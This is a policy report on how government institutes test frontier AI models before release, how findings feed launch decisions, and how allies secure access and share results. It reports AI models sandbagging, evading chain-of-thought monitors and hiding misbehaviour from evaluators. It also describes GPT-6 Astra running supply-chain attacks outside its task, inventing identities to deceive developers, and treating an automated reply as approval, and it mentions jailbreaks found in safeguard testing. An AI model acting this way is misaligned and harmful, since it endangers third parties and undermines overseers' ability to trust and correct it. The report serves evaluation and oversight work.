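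Access to the raw chain of thought is the most useful kind for detecting whether a model recognizes a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded. But the chain of thought reveals only the awareness that a model writes down. With access to internal activations, testers could look for patterns that distinguish tests from ordinary use, even when the written reasoning does not mention a test.

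METR was somewhat reassured because GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was obvious and OpenAI caught and reported it. It thought more serious problems would probably have come to light too. METR also said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A clean result could therefore mean that a model behaves well or that it hides its misbehaviour. METR thinks evaluators could tell which only with deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a normal pre-release test does not provide.

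### Sandbagging

Sandbagging, where a model deliberately fails a capability test, is harder to detect than cheating because the failure can look like an ordinary one. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol and UK AISI's reports on Mythos Preview do not describe any cases of it. This is mildly reassuring, but the reports would also describe no cases if a model had sandbagged without being detected.

Testers can look for inconsistent scores. A model that does very well in general biology but fails simple questions about dangerous viruses may be deliberately underperforming, or its developer may have removed virology from the training data. Another sign of deliberate underperformance is a model solving a hard task that seems harmless but failing an easier one that is obviously dangerous.

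Fine-tuning, which requires AL2 access, is a more direct check. But a large improvement after a little training does not prove sandbagging, because the same training can also correct poor elicitation. The distinction hardly matters for a capability finding, since the first score was too low either way, but it matters a great deal for judging whether the model can be trusted.

Reading the model's reasoning may not be enough. OpenAI found that models of the Astra class could evade the systems it uses to monitor their chain of thought. Most of that evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows that the models can hide their intentions, but not that they do so unprompted. An institute that wants to rule out sandbagging still has to plan for that ability.

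Probes of the model's internal activity, which require AL3 access, may work better. In December 2025 AISI published an auditing game that compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging. The organisers of such a game know which models are sandbagging, so they can count how many the detectors miss and how many other models they wrongly flag. An institute should run a similar exercise before it relies on any detector in a release test.

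### GPT-6 Astra's attacks outside the rules

In September 2026 UK AISI reported a different kind of test, which measured what a model tends to do. The institute gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra a security task in a simulation and checked whether it would attack software outside the task's limits. One example of such an attack is a supply-chain attack, which puts malicious code into software that other people use, so that the code reaches them when they install or update the software.

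GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews.

UK AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, so these percentages do not describe the product that customers use. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that Astra proposed the attack after receiving a summary of earlier failed attempts. That summary could have pushed it towards more extreme methods.

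Astra also often asked for permission before it attacked and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automatic. Because the reply was ambiguous, some of these runs measure how the model interprets vague permission rather than whether it would ignore a clear ban. UK AISI therefore tried clearer instructions that limited the task to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets, which is stronger evidence of a problem.

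The older models never asked for permission but attacked less often. A tester who counted requests for permission as a sign of caution would have ranked the three models in the wrong order.

In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true, because a model may behave better in most situations and worse in a particular one. UK AISI drew on earlier incidents to design its test, so it examined situations where failures had already occurred. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added to its system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

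UK AISI considers awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its test, but thinks Astra might attempt the same behaviour outside one. The comparison between models is more informative than the exact rate, because all three faced similar conditions. The 29.2 per cent rate does not measure how likely Astra is to attack someone in ordinary use. The institute also admits that tests based on past incidents cannot find kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown.

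### What to demand before accepting a finding of low risk

"We found no serious capability" can describe 300 careful attempts or one afternoon of refusals. For a cyber test, a more useful finding would look something like this:

> With its safeguards removed, the release version failed to take over the range in 60 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. Its progress levelled off at step 12, well before the tokens ran out. A stronger model solved the same range last month. Fine-tuning on similar tasks barely changed the score. Our staff read every transcript that the monitor flagged and a random tenth of the others. We have moderate confidence that the model could not take over a similar network on its own.

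The 60 attempts put the plausible success rate below 5 per cent. The levelling off makes weak elicitation less likely, and the fine-tuning result is evidence against sandbagging. The stronger model's success shows that the range is solvable, which matters because a broken range would make every model look safe. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy likewise became much more informative once the Astra models had solved it.

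A reader should also ask when the institute set its thresholds and whether it changed them after seeing the scores. If the institute tested a different version from the one being released, the reader needs evidence that later changes made little difference. Versions with the same name can perform differently, as when only one of the two Mythos Preview checkpoints solved Cooling Tower.

The finding should also include the developer's scores, especially where they differ from the institute's. A difference may come from different tools, a different version of the model or a fault in one of the tests, and the institute should be able to say which it thinks is most likely. If it can't, it should lower its confidence in the finding.

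A low capability score is also not evidence of how a model will behave. The sample finding would not show whether the model follows its instructions when it works as an agent, so the institute would need a separate test with realistic tasks, clear limits and a check for evaluation awareness. If the testers never had a version without safeguards, or had no time to read the transcripts, they should report the risk as unknown, not low.

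## Reporting findings and using them in the release decision

After testing a model, an institute has to get the findings to people who can act on them before the launch. Suppose testers discover that the model's filters let through dangerous virology advice when a user splits the question across several messages. The developer needs the exact prompts to reproduce the fault. Security agencies need to know which attackers the advice would help, and the minister needs to know how serious the danger is and what the options are.

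| Finding | Goes to | When | Reason to publish | Reason to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect, with the prompts that trigger it | Developer | The same day | Other developers can look for the same fault | Attackers can use it until the developer fixes it |
| Threat finding, such as which step of an attack becomes easier | Security agencies | Once a specialist confirms it | Hospitals, banks and others can prepare | It may teach attackers or expose intelligence |
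| Judgement of the risk, with a confidence level | Ministers | While the launch can still change | Voters can see whether ministers took the advice | Officials may write less frankly |
| Summary of tests and results | Public | At release | Outsiders can check the reasoning | Developers may share less next time |

Defects are the easiest case because security researchers already have a custom of keeping a flaw private until the vendor has had time to fix it, and then publishing it. If the same flaw affects several companies' models, the institute should warn all of them before it publishes.

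An institute can often publish its conclusion about a threat without publishing the method. UK AISI released its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview within a week, according to CEPA. If a hospital learns that a model can take over weakly defended networks, it can act on that without knowing how the model does it.

In June 2026, US National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre continued to test models and advise other agencies. Republican Senator Budd urged the White House in a letter to let CAISI publish again (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He pointed out that the centre's public work had compared leading Chinese models with American ones, so the halt in publication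 also deprived the administration of evidence it might want to use.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) reasonably proposes that, at a minimum, the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, and promptly announce any restriction. The administration has so far resisted disclosing even less than that. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the administration declined to hand over key documents about its testing framework, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

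### Advising without deciding

Zelikow and colleagues wanted evaluators to inform the release decision but leave it to elected governments. Testers can estimate how much a model would help an attacker, but they have no special knowledge of what a delay would cost the economy or how it would affect relations with allies. Voters also cannot remove a chief scientist who weighs these things badly.

Keeping the roles apart also protects the tests from bias. An institute that had approved a model would have a reason to play down later evidence that the approval was a mistake. If it expected to be blamed for every accident, it might also exaggerate risks.

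Companies are more likely to be candid with testers who keep their distance from regulators, but testers who discover that a company is hiding a serious danger should be able to report it. The institute should tell developers in advance what it will pass on to a regulator. This should include urgent dangers and false statements, but not ordinary defects that the company is already fixing.

An institute that only advises may be ignored. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argued in July that this had happened to CAISI, the American centre. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the Commerce Department restricted them, but its results apparently had little influence. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

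UK AISI has no more legal power than CAISI, yet Transformer considers it more influential. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. UK AISI also had more than three times the staff, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advised the prime minister on AI. Money and connections can apparently make up for some of the missing legal power. But companies want to fix faulty filters anyway, so UK AISI's success with them does not show that an institute that can only advise could stop a dangerous launch.

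Requiring a minister to respond to the institute's warnings would help without turning the institute into a regulator. If the institute reported a severe danger, a named minister would have to answer in writing before the launch. The minister could still reject the advice, but if no answer came, the institute could take the matter to a committee of the legislature.

### What OpenAI fixed

The best-documented changes are to OpenAI's safeguards in 2025. UK AISI began attacking the company's protections against biological misuse that May, before ChatGPT Agent launched in July and GPT-5 in August. The testers had prototypes of the safeguards and could read the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so the testers could keep working.

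The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI reported a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the system, and the testers tried again. The testers wrote more than a dozen detailed reports, according to OpenAI. Some led the company to change the product or how it enforced its rules, and others led it to retrain its classifiers, the programs that recognise dangerous content. One group of faults let harmful material pass in or out without triggering any moderation.

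By the end, UK AISI considered the full system substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that triggered many warnings, so an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one.

CEPA reports that OpenAI fixed all of the flaws before it released GPT-5. OpenAI itself describes a range of fixes, made during work that continued through both launches, but does not claim to have fixed every flaw beforehand. The company also had other testers, so UK AISI cannot take full credit for the improvement. VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers with relevant PhDs submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT Agent, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds.

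CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but it made its best-known finding, the two flaws described in the previous section, while testing the released product. An attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could access in that session, and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, which it could not have done if it had published the weights.

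### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies instead of the public, after two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked it to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described the request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

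OpenAI had been showing officials GPT-5.6 for about a month. It knew it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

The stated evidence for the limit was thin. An unnamed source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards. OpenAI rated the model High for cyber risk, one level below Critical, the top of its scale. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. These results came from the company that wanted to launch the model, so the government had good reason to check them,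 but it published no results of its own to justify the limit.

Accounts also differ on who approved the customers. The Decoder reported that Sam Altman wrote to staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". OpenAI publicly described a milder process in which it shared names and the government gave feedback. A White House official later denied that the government required or granted any permission. The denial may be legally correct, since the executive order rules out compulsory licensing, but a company that admits only customers whom officials have accepted is in practice working under an approval system.

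During the preview, CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios. The company also planned two more weeks of human attempts to break its safeguards. On 7 July it announced a public launch on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release. Because CAISI was no longer publishing its assessments, outsiders cannot tell whether its tests uncovered a problem, led to a fix or confirmed what OpenAI had already reported. The episode shows that the government can obtain a delay without legal power, but it is weak evidence that test findings guided the decision.

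The administration was divided. David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser, warned that restricting access departed from the president's strategy of winning the AI race through innovation. Officials also disagreed about who should do the testing. Some resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

Dean Ball, a former administration adviser, objected to what he called an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. Other critics pointed out that a company had no published criteria to meet and nowhere to appeal. OpenAI accepted the limit as the quickest route to a wide release, but did not want it to become the long-term default because it kept the model from cyber defenders and partners abroad. Some investors objected more to uncertainty than to regulation. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI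 and Anthropic, said in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* that he supports clear rules but that it is hard to build with "a moving target".

The complaint about rules is stronger than the complaint about competition. If leading Chinese models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks, as UK AISI estimates, a 13-day delay would use up at most about a tenth of the lead. Axios mentions two other evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up. If those evaluations are right, the delay hurt American companies more but protected the public less, because attackers could have used a Chinese model.

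### Between release and refusal

De Mooy wants every review to end in one of a fixed set of outcomes, with written reasons, and release to be the default if time runs out. This would protect developers from an endless review, and it would be fair to testers as long as the time limit starts only when they have working access.

Four responses fall between an ordinary release and a refusal.

| Response | Evidence needed to impose it | Evidence needed to end it |
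|---|---|---|
| Fix and retest | An attack on the safeguards that testers can repeat | The attack and close variants fail on the version customers will get |
| Delay while owners patch their systems | Confirmed flaws in widely used software that the model can find or exploit | Owners have patched the most important systems, or an agreed date has passed |
| Limited customers | High capability, safeguards not yet strong enough for the public, and customers who can use the model for defence | Safeguards withstand further tests, or an equally capable model is freely available |
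| Stronger monitoring | Misuse takes many attempts, and the monitor catches a known share of them | Later tests show that the risk was lower than it seemed |

The retest is easy to skip in the rush before a launch, and without it a government can't tell whether the company's fixes were enough. After UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder.

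Delaying a release to allow patching helps only if somebody uses the time. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected partners in April so they could strengthen their defences before wider release. The executive order added a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Some industrial equipment takes years to update, so waiting for every system to be patched would in effect mean refusing the release.

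Limiting who can use a model makes sense when it is about equally useful to attackers and defenders. This helps less when the model breaks rules unprompted, because it can do so even when the customer means well. The developer would have to retrain such a model or restrict what it can do without a person's approval.

Monitoring can work even when it misses most attempts. If an attacker needs 50 attempts to develop a jailbreak and the monitor has a 10 per cent chance of catching each one, the chance of escaping notice is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5 per cent. An attacker who spreads the work over ten accounts can continue after losing several of them, so testers should check whether the developer can link accounts.

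Inconclusive evidence can be enough to justify some precautions. OpenAI gave GPT-5 its stronger biological safeguards without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. That standard is sensible for extra monitoring, which has little effect on most customers. A long delay or a release limited to a few customers affects them much more, so it needs better evidence.

### Trusted partners

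When Anthropic and OpenAI first limited access to their models, they chose the customers themselves, through programmes called Project Glasswing and Daybreak. The executive order asks developers and the government to choose these early users, called "trusted partners", together. By mid-July the administration was dictating who got access, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report based on two unnamed sources.

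De Mooy puts the number of organisations with access in August at roughly 100 and complains that the government has not published criteria for choosing them. She calls the result an industrial policy without accountability. Early access is certainly worth money, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as perhaps one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. A security company could build products on a new model before its rivals could, and a bank could search its own software for flaws weeks before criminals had the same tool.

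Partners may also have to disclose sensitive information and agree to continue working with the government, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. Without published terms, a company cannot judge whether membership is worth those obligations.

Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favours large companies. These companies have seen the wider testing framework, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. A coalition from the political left and right wants the government to publish the framework.

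Mingyan Liu's paper for the Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria for partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on an organisation's function and could include how many people rely on its systems, whether it can repair the flaws it finds, and whether it can keep its access secure. Keeping the partners' names secret may be justified, because thieves could use a list to choose whose credentials to steal, but that reason doesn't apply to the criteria.

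Function-based criteria would also help smaller organisations. The executive order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, but few of them have staff who could use a frontier model to examine their software. Giving access to the companies that maintain that software would often do more good, provided they had to send the fixes to all their customers. If the government turns down an applicant, it should give a written reason and a chance to appeal, especially if a competitor is already on the list.

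## Securing access for partners that do not host the developers

A country that hosts AI developers can stop them from sharing models with an allied institute, even one with a good team and a secure test site. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners, and in September it reportedly asked two developers to keep new models from British testers. It relented both times, but an institute that gets only a few weeks with a model before launch can lose the whole test to a short interruption.

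### The June directive

When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April, only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate it at first, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit*. Other European allies and EU institutions pressed for access. In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, its programme for selected early users, to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It also offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiations.

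Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national", including its own foreign employees. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* attributes the order to the technology's importance to national security and a disagreement over a possible jailbreak that adversaries might exploit. Anthropic cut off every customer to avoid the difficulties of barring only foreign nationals. The EU lost its access within days of being offered it.

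Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the restrictions ended. On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. On 30 June it lifted the directive. Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day, and Anthropic began working with the government to extend Mythos access to partners abroad.

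UK AISI was fortunate in the timing of the directive. Anthropic's documents on Mythos and Fable list weaknesses that the institute found, so it had probably done much of its work by then. If the directive had come in May, it could have ended the evaluation halfway through. By late July the institute was running Mythos 5 in its cyber tests.

### How export control reaches a test

Export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national in California, American law can treat this as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". A British tester therefore can't avoid the rules by flying to the developer's office.

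It is debatable whether asking a model questions counts as an export under the ordinary rules, because the user receives answers and not weights or source code. The June directive applied either way, since it covered all access by foreign nationals. Testers in London could not use the models, and neither could foreign researchers at an American evaluator or the foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have prepared a reduced-safeguard version. Americans working for UK AISI were not foreign nationals, but testing the models for a foreign government would almost certainly have defeated the purpose of the order.

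Deeper access increases the legal risk because internal reports on training methods look much more like controlled technology than a chatbot's answers do. A partner that negotiates AL3 access therefore needs export clearance more than one that only sends the model questions.

A partner can ask the host country for a standing licence that names its institute and covers future models, technical documents and the exchange of findings. The United States set a precedent in defence trade in 2024, when it eased its controls for Britain and Australia, its partners in the AUKUS security pact. The US government could still revoke such a licence, but only openly. Without a licence, an institute may hear only from the developer that a model is unavailable.

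### The debate around NATO's Ankara summit

NATO leaders were due to meet in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the directive ended. The Next Web, citing Politico, reported that allies were frustrated that Washington decided which of them could use the most capable models. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies could have every capability their adversaries had if they moved first. Senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to attend partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access.

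The formal agenda left little room for the dispute. An official expected the closing statement to mention AI and cyber only briefly, and the State Department's cyber bureau was not sending anyone. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who used to lead NATO's cyber policy, said that allies avoid formal discussion of subjects on which they lack consensus. She expected them to talk on the sidelines instead.

Much of this debate concerned using the models for defence, which requires different access from testing them. A bank can search its own software for flaws with a model that still has most of its safeguards, but its government learns little from this about what the model could do for an attacker. RUSI therefore distinguishes between access for governments, independent evaluators and cyber defenders. NATO might eventually negotiate defensive access for all its members, but its 32 governments avoid discussing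 the subject and are unlikely to agree on who should test unreleased models. A few governments with working institutes have a better chance of agreeing.

### Britain loses and regains access

Over the summer, the White House began dictating who got early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so the companies had a reason to check with the US government before sharing a model with anyone abroad.

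In September, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In the letter, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. The accounts are compatible because Anthropic's statement describes who had the model but not why. De Zoete added that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint.

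On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* also attributes the loss of Mythos 5.1 to the request. If that is right, Washington made the request well before Politico reported it.

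A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That fits the British test of GPT-6 Astra only if the policy let allies test a model before launch once the Americans had finished. The British had not yet had a turn to test Mythos 5.1 by the time of the letter.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. He attributed this to several weeks of talks with the US government and developers, including a gathering with King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland.

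The announcement showed less than it seemed to, because the only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. When reporters asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

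UK AISI's access to OpenAI's models had resumed in practice by November, when it spent four days testing a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Its access to Anthropic's models was less clear, since the October statements did not mention whether it had received Mythos 5.1.

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced another £500 million for testing frontier AI, strengthening cyber defences and protecting public services. The money will help the institute but will not make access to models more secure. Countries that accept Burnham's offer of British expertise will also depend on which models the US government lets Britain access.

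Politics could disrupt access again, because Britain relies on the Trump administration for models to test while campaigning for rules that the president opposes. Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* contrasts this with President Trump's dismissal of international guardrails.

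### Should the host country test first?

The official quoted by Politico said the White House wanted to review new models and secure American systems before partners received the models. According to The Next Web, Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified US systems within hours during a government test, which gave the government good reason to fix the flaws before more people could look for them.

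A second test site also means more people with access, and more passwords and records that could leak. In July, agents being tested at UK AISI attacked outsiders, and Washington could cite this as a reason to exclude Britain. But OpenAI and Anthropic had similar failures in their own tests, so the failures are a better reason to adopt common containment rules than to exclude Britain.

The official's other reason was that the developers are American companies. This explains why Washington can insist on going first, but not why doing so makes anyone safer. Officials may also have a reason they would rather not discuss. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic engineers help the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries. If so, the agency might prefer that fewer foreign governments understand the model.

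Allies can reply that they face the same dangers. Their hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones. An OpenAI agent accessed information on an Australian government website without permission, and Burnham told Parliament that AI tools had enabled the November cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. These incidents make it hard to treat the risk as only an American problem, though nobody has shown that earlier access to a model would have prevented either one.

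Delayed access also gives a partner less time to prepare. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, a partner that receives a closed model 30 days late loses between a seventh and a quarter of the time before anyone can download a similar model.

The United States may also lose useful evidence if it restricts its allies' access. Its own centre had stopped publishing its findings, so British results were useful to American hospitals and legislators as well as to ministers in London. Chatham House argues that keeping foreign institutes out weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis. Its claim that restricting allies does nothing for American readiness is harder to accept, because a short head start could help US agencies patch their systems.

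The American reasons for testing first justify a short head start better than a long wait for partners. Suppose a developer supplies a model 30 days before launch. If US agencies have sole access for the first 20 days, a partner gets about seven working days, far short of the 20 that the EU's code treats as appropriate. A five-day head start would leave about 18 working days. Patching may take much longer than five days, but a careful partner that tests through the developer's servers poses little risk to unpatched American systems. If an early result revealed a grave danger to those systems, the US government could ask for more time for that test.

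### What a partner could have done in September

The three models launched on 22 September went on sale, but Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations, so it posed a different problem. The table shows what each way of securing access could have achieved.

| Means | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise the host lacks | A stronger case against the request, but no guarantee | The same |
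| Agreement between governments | Access before launch, after a fixed American head start | Access, or a written refusal that ministers could challenge |
| Contract with the developer | A legal reason for the developer to decline the request | The same, if the contract covered limited releases |
| Market power | A right to demand access once on sale | Nothing, because it was not on sale in the partner's market |
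| Testing after release | Tests from launch day, with safeguards on | Nothing |
| Testing open-weight models | An estimate of what attackers could already download | The same |
| Building its own model | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

NDTV Profit describes UK AISI as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models, and developers already valued its expertise. Neither prevented the September request, which came from the White House, where that expertise mattered less. Expertise would protect access better if American agencies relied on British results for their own decisions, for instance because UK AISI had a cyber range they lacked. Withholding a model from UK AISI would then deprive those agencies of results they used. A smaller partner could aim for the same position in one narrow field, such as attacks on a particular kind of industrial equipment.

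### Written agreements

In October Narayan attributed Britain's renewed access to "the conversations we've had". Neither government appears to have published any terms, so outsiders can't tell whether Washington dropped its review, shortened it or let Britain test while it was under way.

A written agreement should limit the American head start, cover models released only to selected organisations and include the export licence. It should also require Washington to give reasons for any refusal of access and a date for reconsidering. A treaty would be the firmest commitment, but it needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. An agreement between the two administrations would be quicker, though a president could abandon it. Even so, it would have helped in September, because Britain could have cited an agreed text within days instead of lobbying for weeks.

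Congress could make such an arrangement more durable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed American AI legislation on 30 November. According to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*, his proposals include placing outside evaluators inside the companies and giving the government power to halt dangerous models. Such a law could also allow developers to share unreleased models with named allied institutes. Allies would need to ask for this while Congress is still writing the bill.

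A partner can also sign a binding contract with the developer. This might have helped in September, because the White House had issued a request, not an order, and Anthropic could have replied that it already had a legal duty to supply the model. RUSI similarly argues that common standards would give companies more political weight to resist pressure.

But Anthropic was in a weak position to refuse. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and the June directive had shown what could follow a disagreement. A lawful export order would also override a contract. Microsoft has gone further for its European customers, promising to go to court if any government orders it to suspend cloud services there. AI developers could make the same promise to testing institutes, although a court case might well continue past the model's launch.

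### Market power

The EU has a much larger market than Britain and a legal right to examine models on sale there, but in June these advantages did not protect the access it had negotiated. If an American order conflicted with a European demand, a company would probably withdraw its model from Europe, because it can't easily leave the United States.

In September the Commission could have requested access to Opus 5.5 and the two OpenAI models once they were on sale in the EU, but not before launch. It had no comparable right to request access to a model available only in the United States.

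Some British politicians want stricter rules for American developers. Britain could require a test before a model goes on sale there, which would give companies a reason to argue Britain's case in Washington. But companies might instead delay their British launches, leaving British users without the model but still exposed to attackers who use it elsewhere. Starting with government purchasing is safer, because a department could refuse to buy a model that UK AISI had not tested while everyone else could still use it.

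### Testing without Washington's permission

UK AISI could have bought access to the three September models on the day they launched, but it would have lost the chance to get faults fixed before release. Safeguards on ordinary access also hide some abilities. Findings made after release can still lead to action. Representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told a British parliamentary committee that they would act on warnings from UK AISI or the intelligence agencies, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. Anthropic's representative said it would withdraw a model if the evidence of danger was convincing. Both companies cautioned that they do not always control models that other companies host.

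Testing after release would not cover a model like Mythos 5.1, which may be too dangerous for general release and is therefore among those a government most needs to understand. Such testing should be every partner's fallback, but it cannot replace an agreement that covers models with restricted access.

Partners can test open-weight models without needing the developer to grant access, and the US review process will apply only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Testing open-weight models also keeps a team in practice when access to closed ones is interrupted, including in the AL3 methods that developers of closed models seldom allow.

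UK AISI estimates that a leading open model released in September would have been about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released between February and May. Ministers would have learned from tests of that model what many attackers could already use, but not what Mythos 5.1 added. RUSI is sceptical of such estimates and thinks closed models are still better at the most advanced reasoning about how to exploit software flaws. A partner should therefore not assume that tests of today's open models will reveal all the dangers it will face next spring.

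### Building a model at home

A partner that builds its own frontier model becomes a host country, so it can set the rules for that model and has something to offer other governments in return for access to theirs. In Britain, a group including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK has announced plans for what it calls a fully sovereign frontier model. The European Commission has proposed measures to expand infrastructure for frontier AI.

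Building a British model would not have helped in September. It would have revealed little about the abilities of Mythos 5.1, and a model well behind the frontier would not have persuaded the White House to share. It also probably would not make Britain fully independent, since the country would still need foreign chips. A leading model would cost several times UK AISI's annual budget, and the developer would have to keep spending to stay near the frontier. There may be good economic or military reasons to build one, but it is the slowest and most expensive way to secure access for testers, and a government should not fund it at the expense of the institute that does the testing.

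## Dividing the work and sharing results among partners

Few governments have the resources to test every frontier model in every dangerous field, and allies that trust one another's results do not all need to run the same tests. Allies already share methods and software fairly freely, but they share much less about unreleased models. Each government still has to arrange its own access to those models.

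### What partners can share

The table runs from the easiest thing to share to the hardest.

| What partners share | Main barrier | Way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Staff time; a few methods, such as jailbreaks, would help attackers | Publish the general method and send the sensitive part to named people |
| Software | A fault affects everyone who uses it | Open-source code, with a second tool for the most important results |
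| Test sets | Wear, because each use may leak questions into training data | The owner runs the test and shares the scores |
| Summary findings | Trade secrets and classification | An access agreement that lets the institute brief named partners |
| Full transcripts | Trade secrets, dangerous instructions, clues to classified questions | Partners' staff read them at the institute that holds them |
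| Staff | Security clearance and export rules | Long secondments, with clearance and licence arranged beforehand |
| Cyber ranges and computing | Cost, and export rules on attack tools | Partners log in remotely at booked times |
| Model access | Permission from the developer and the host country | A partner sends its test to an institute that has the model |

American export rules generally do not cover publicly available software and information, so partners can share Inspect across borders without a licence. Sharing a cyber range that contains working attacks on real industrial equipment might require one.

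It would be better for one institute to run a private test set and send its partners the scores than for each partner to run it. If five partners each ran the same private biology questions on eight new models a year, the questions would pass through developers' servers 40 times instead of eight. The partners could still split the cost of writing new questions, which would be $50,000 each at the earlier estimate of $250,000 for 100 biology questions.

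The Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends sharing as much as possible but withholding sensitive details, such as biological or cyber test data and new jailbreaks. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls this "selective disclosure". It is a good rule for publication but would be too cautious between close partners, who often need the withheld details to check a result.

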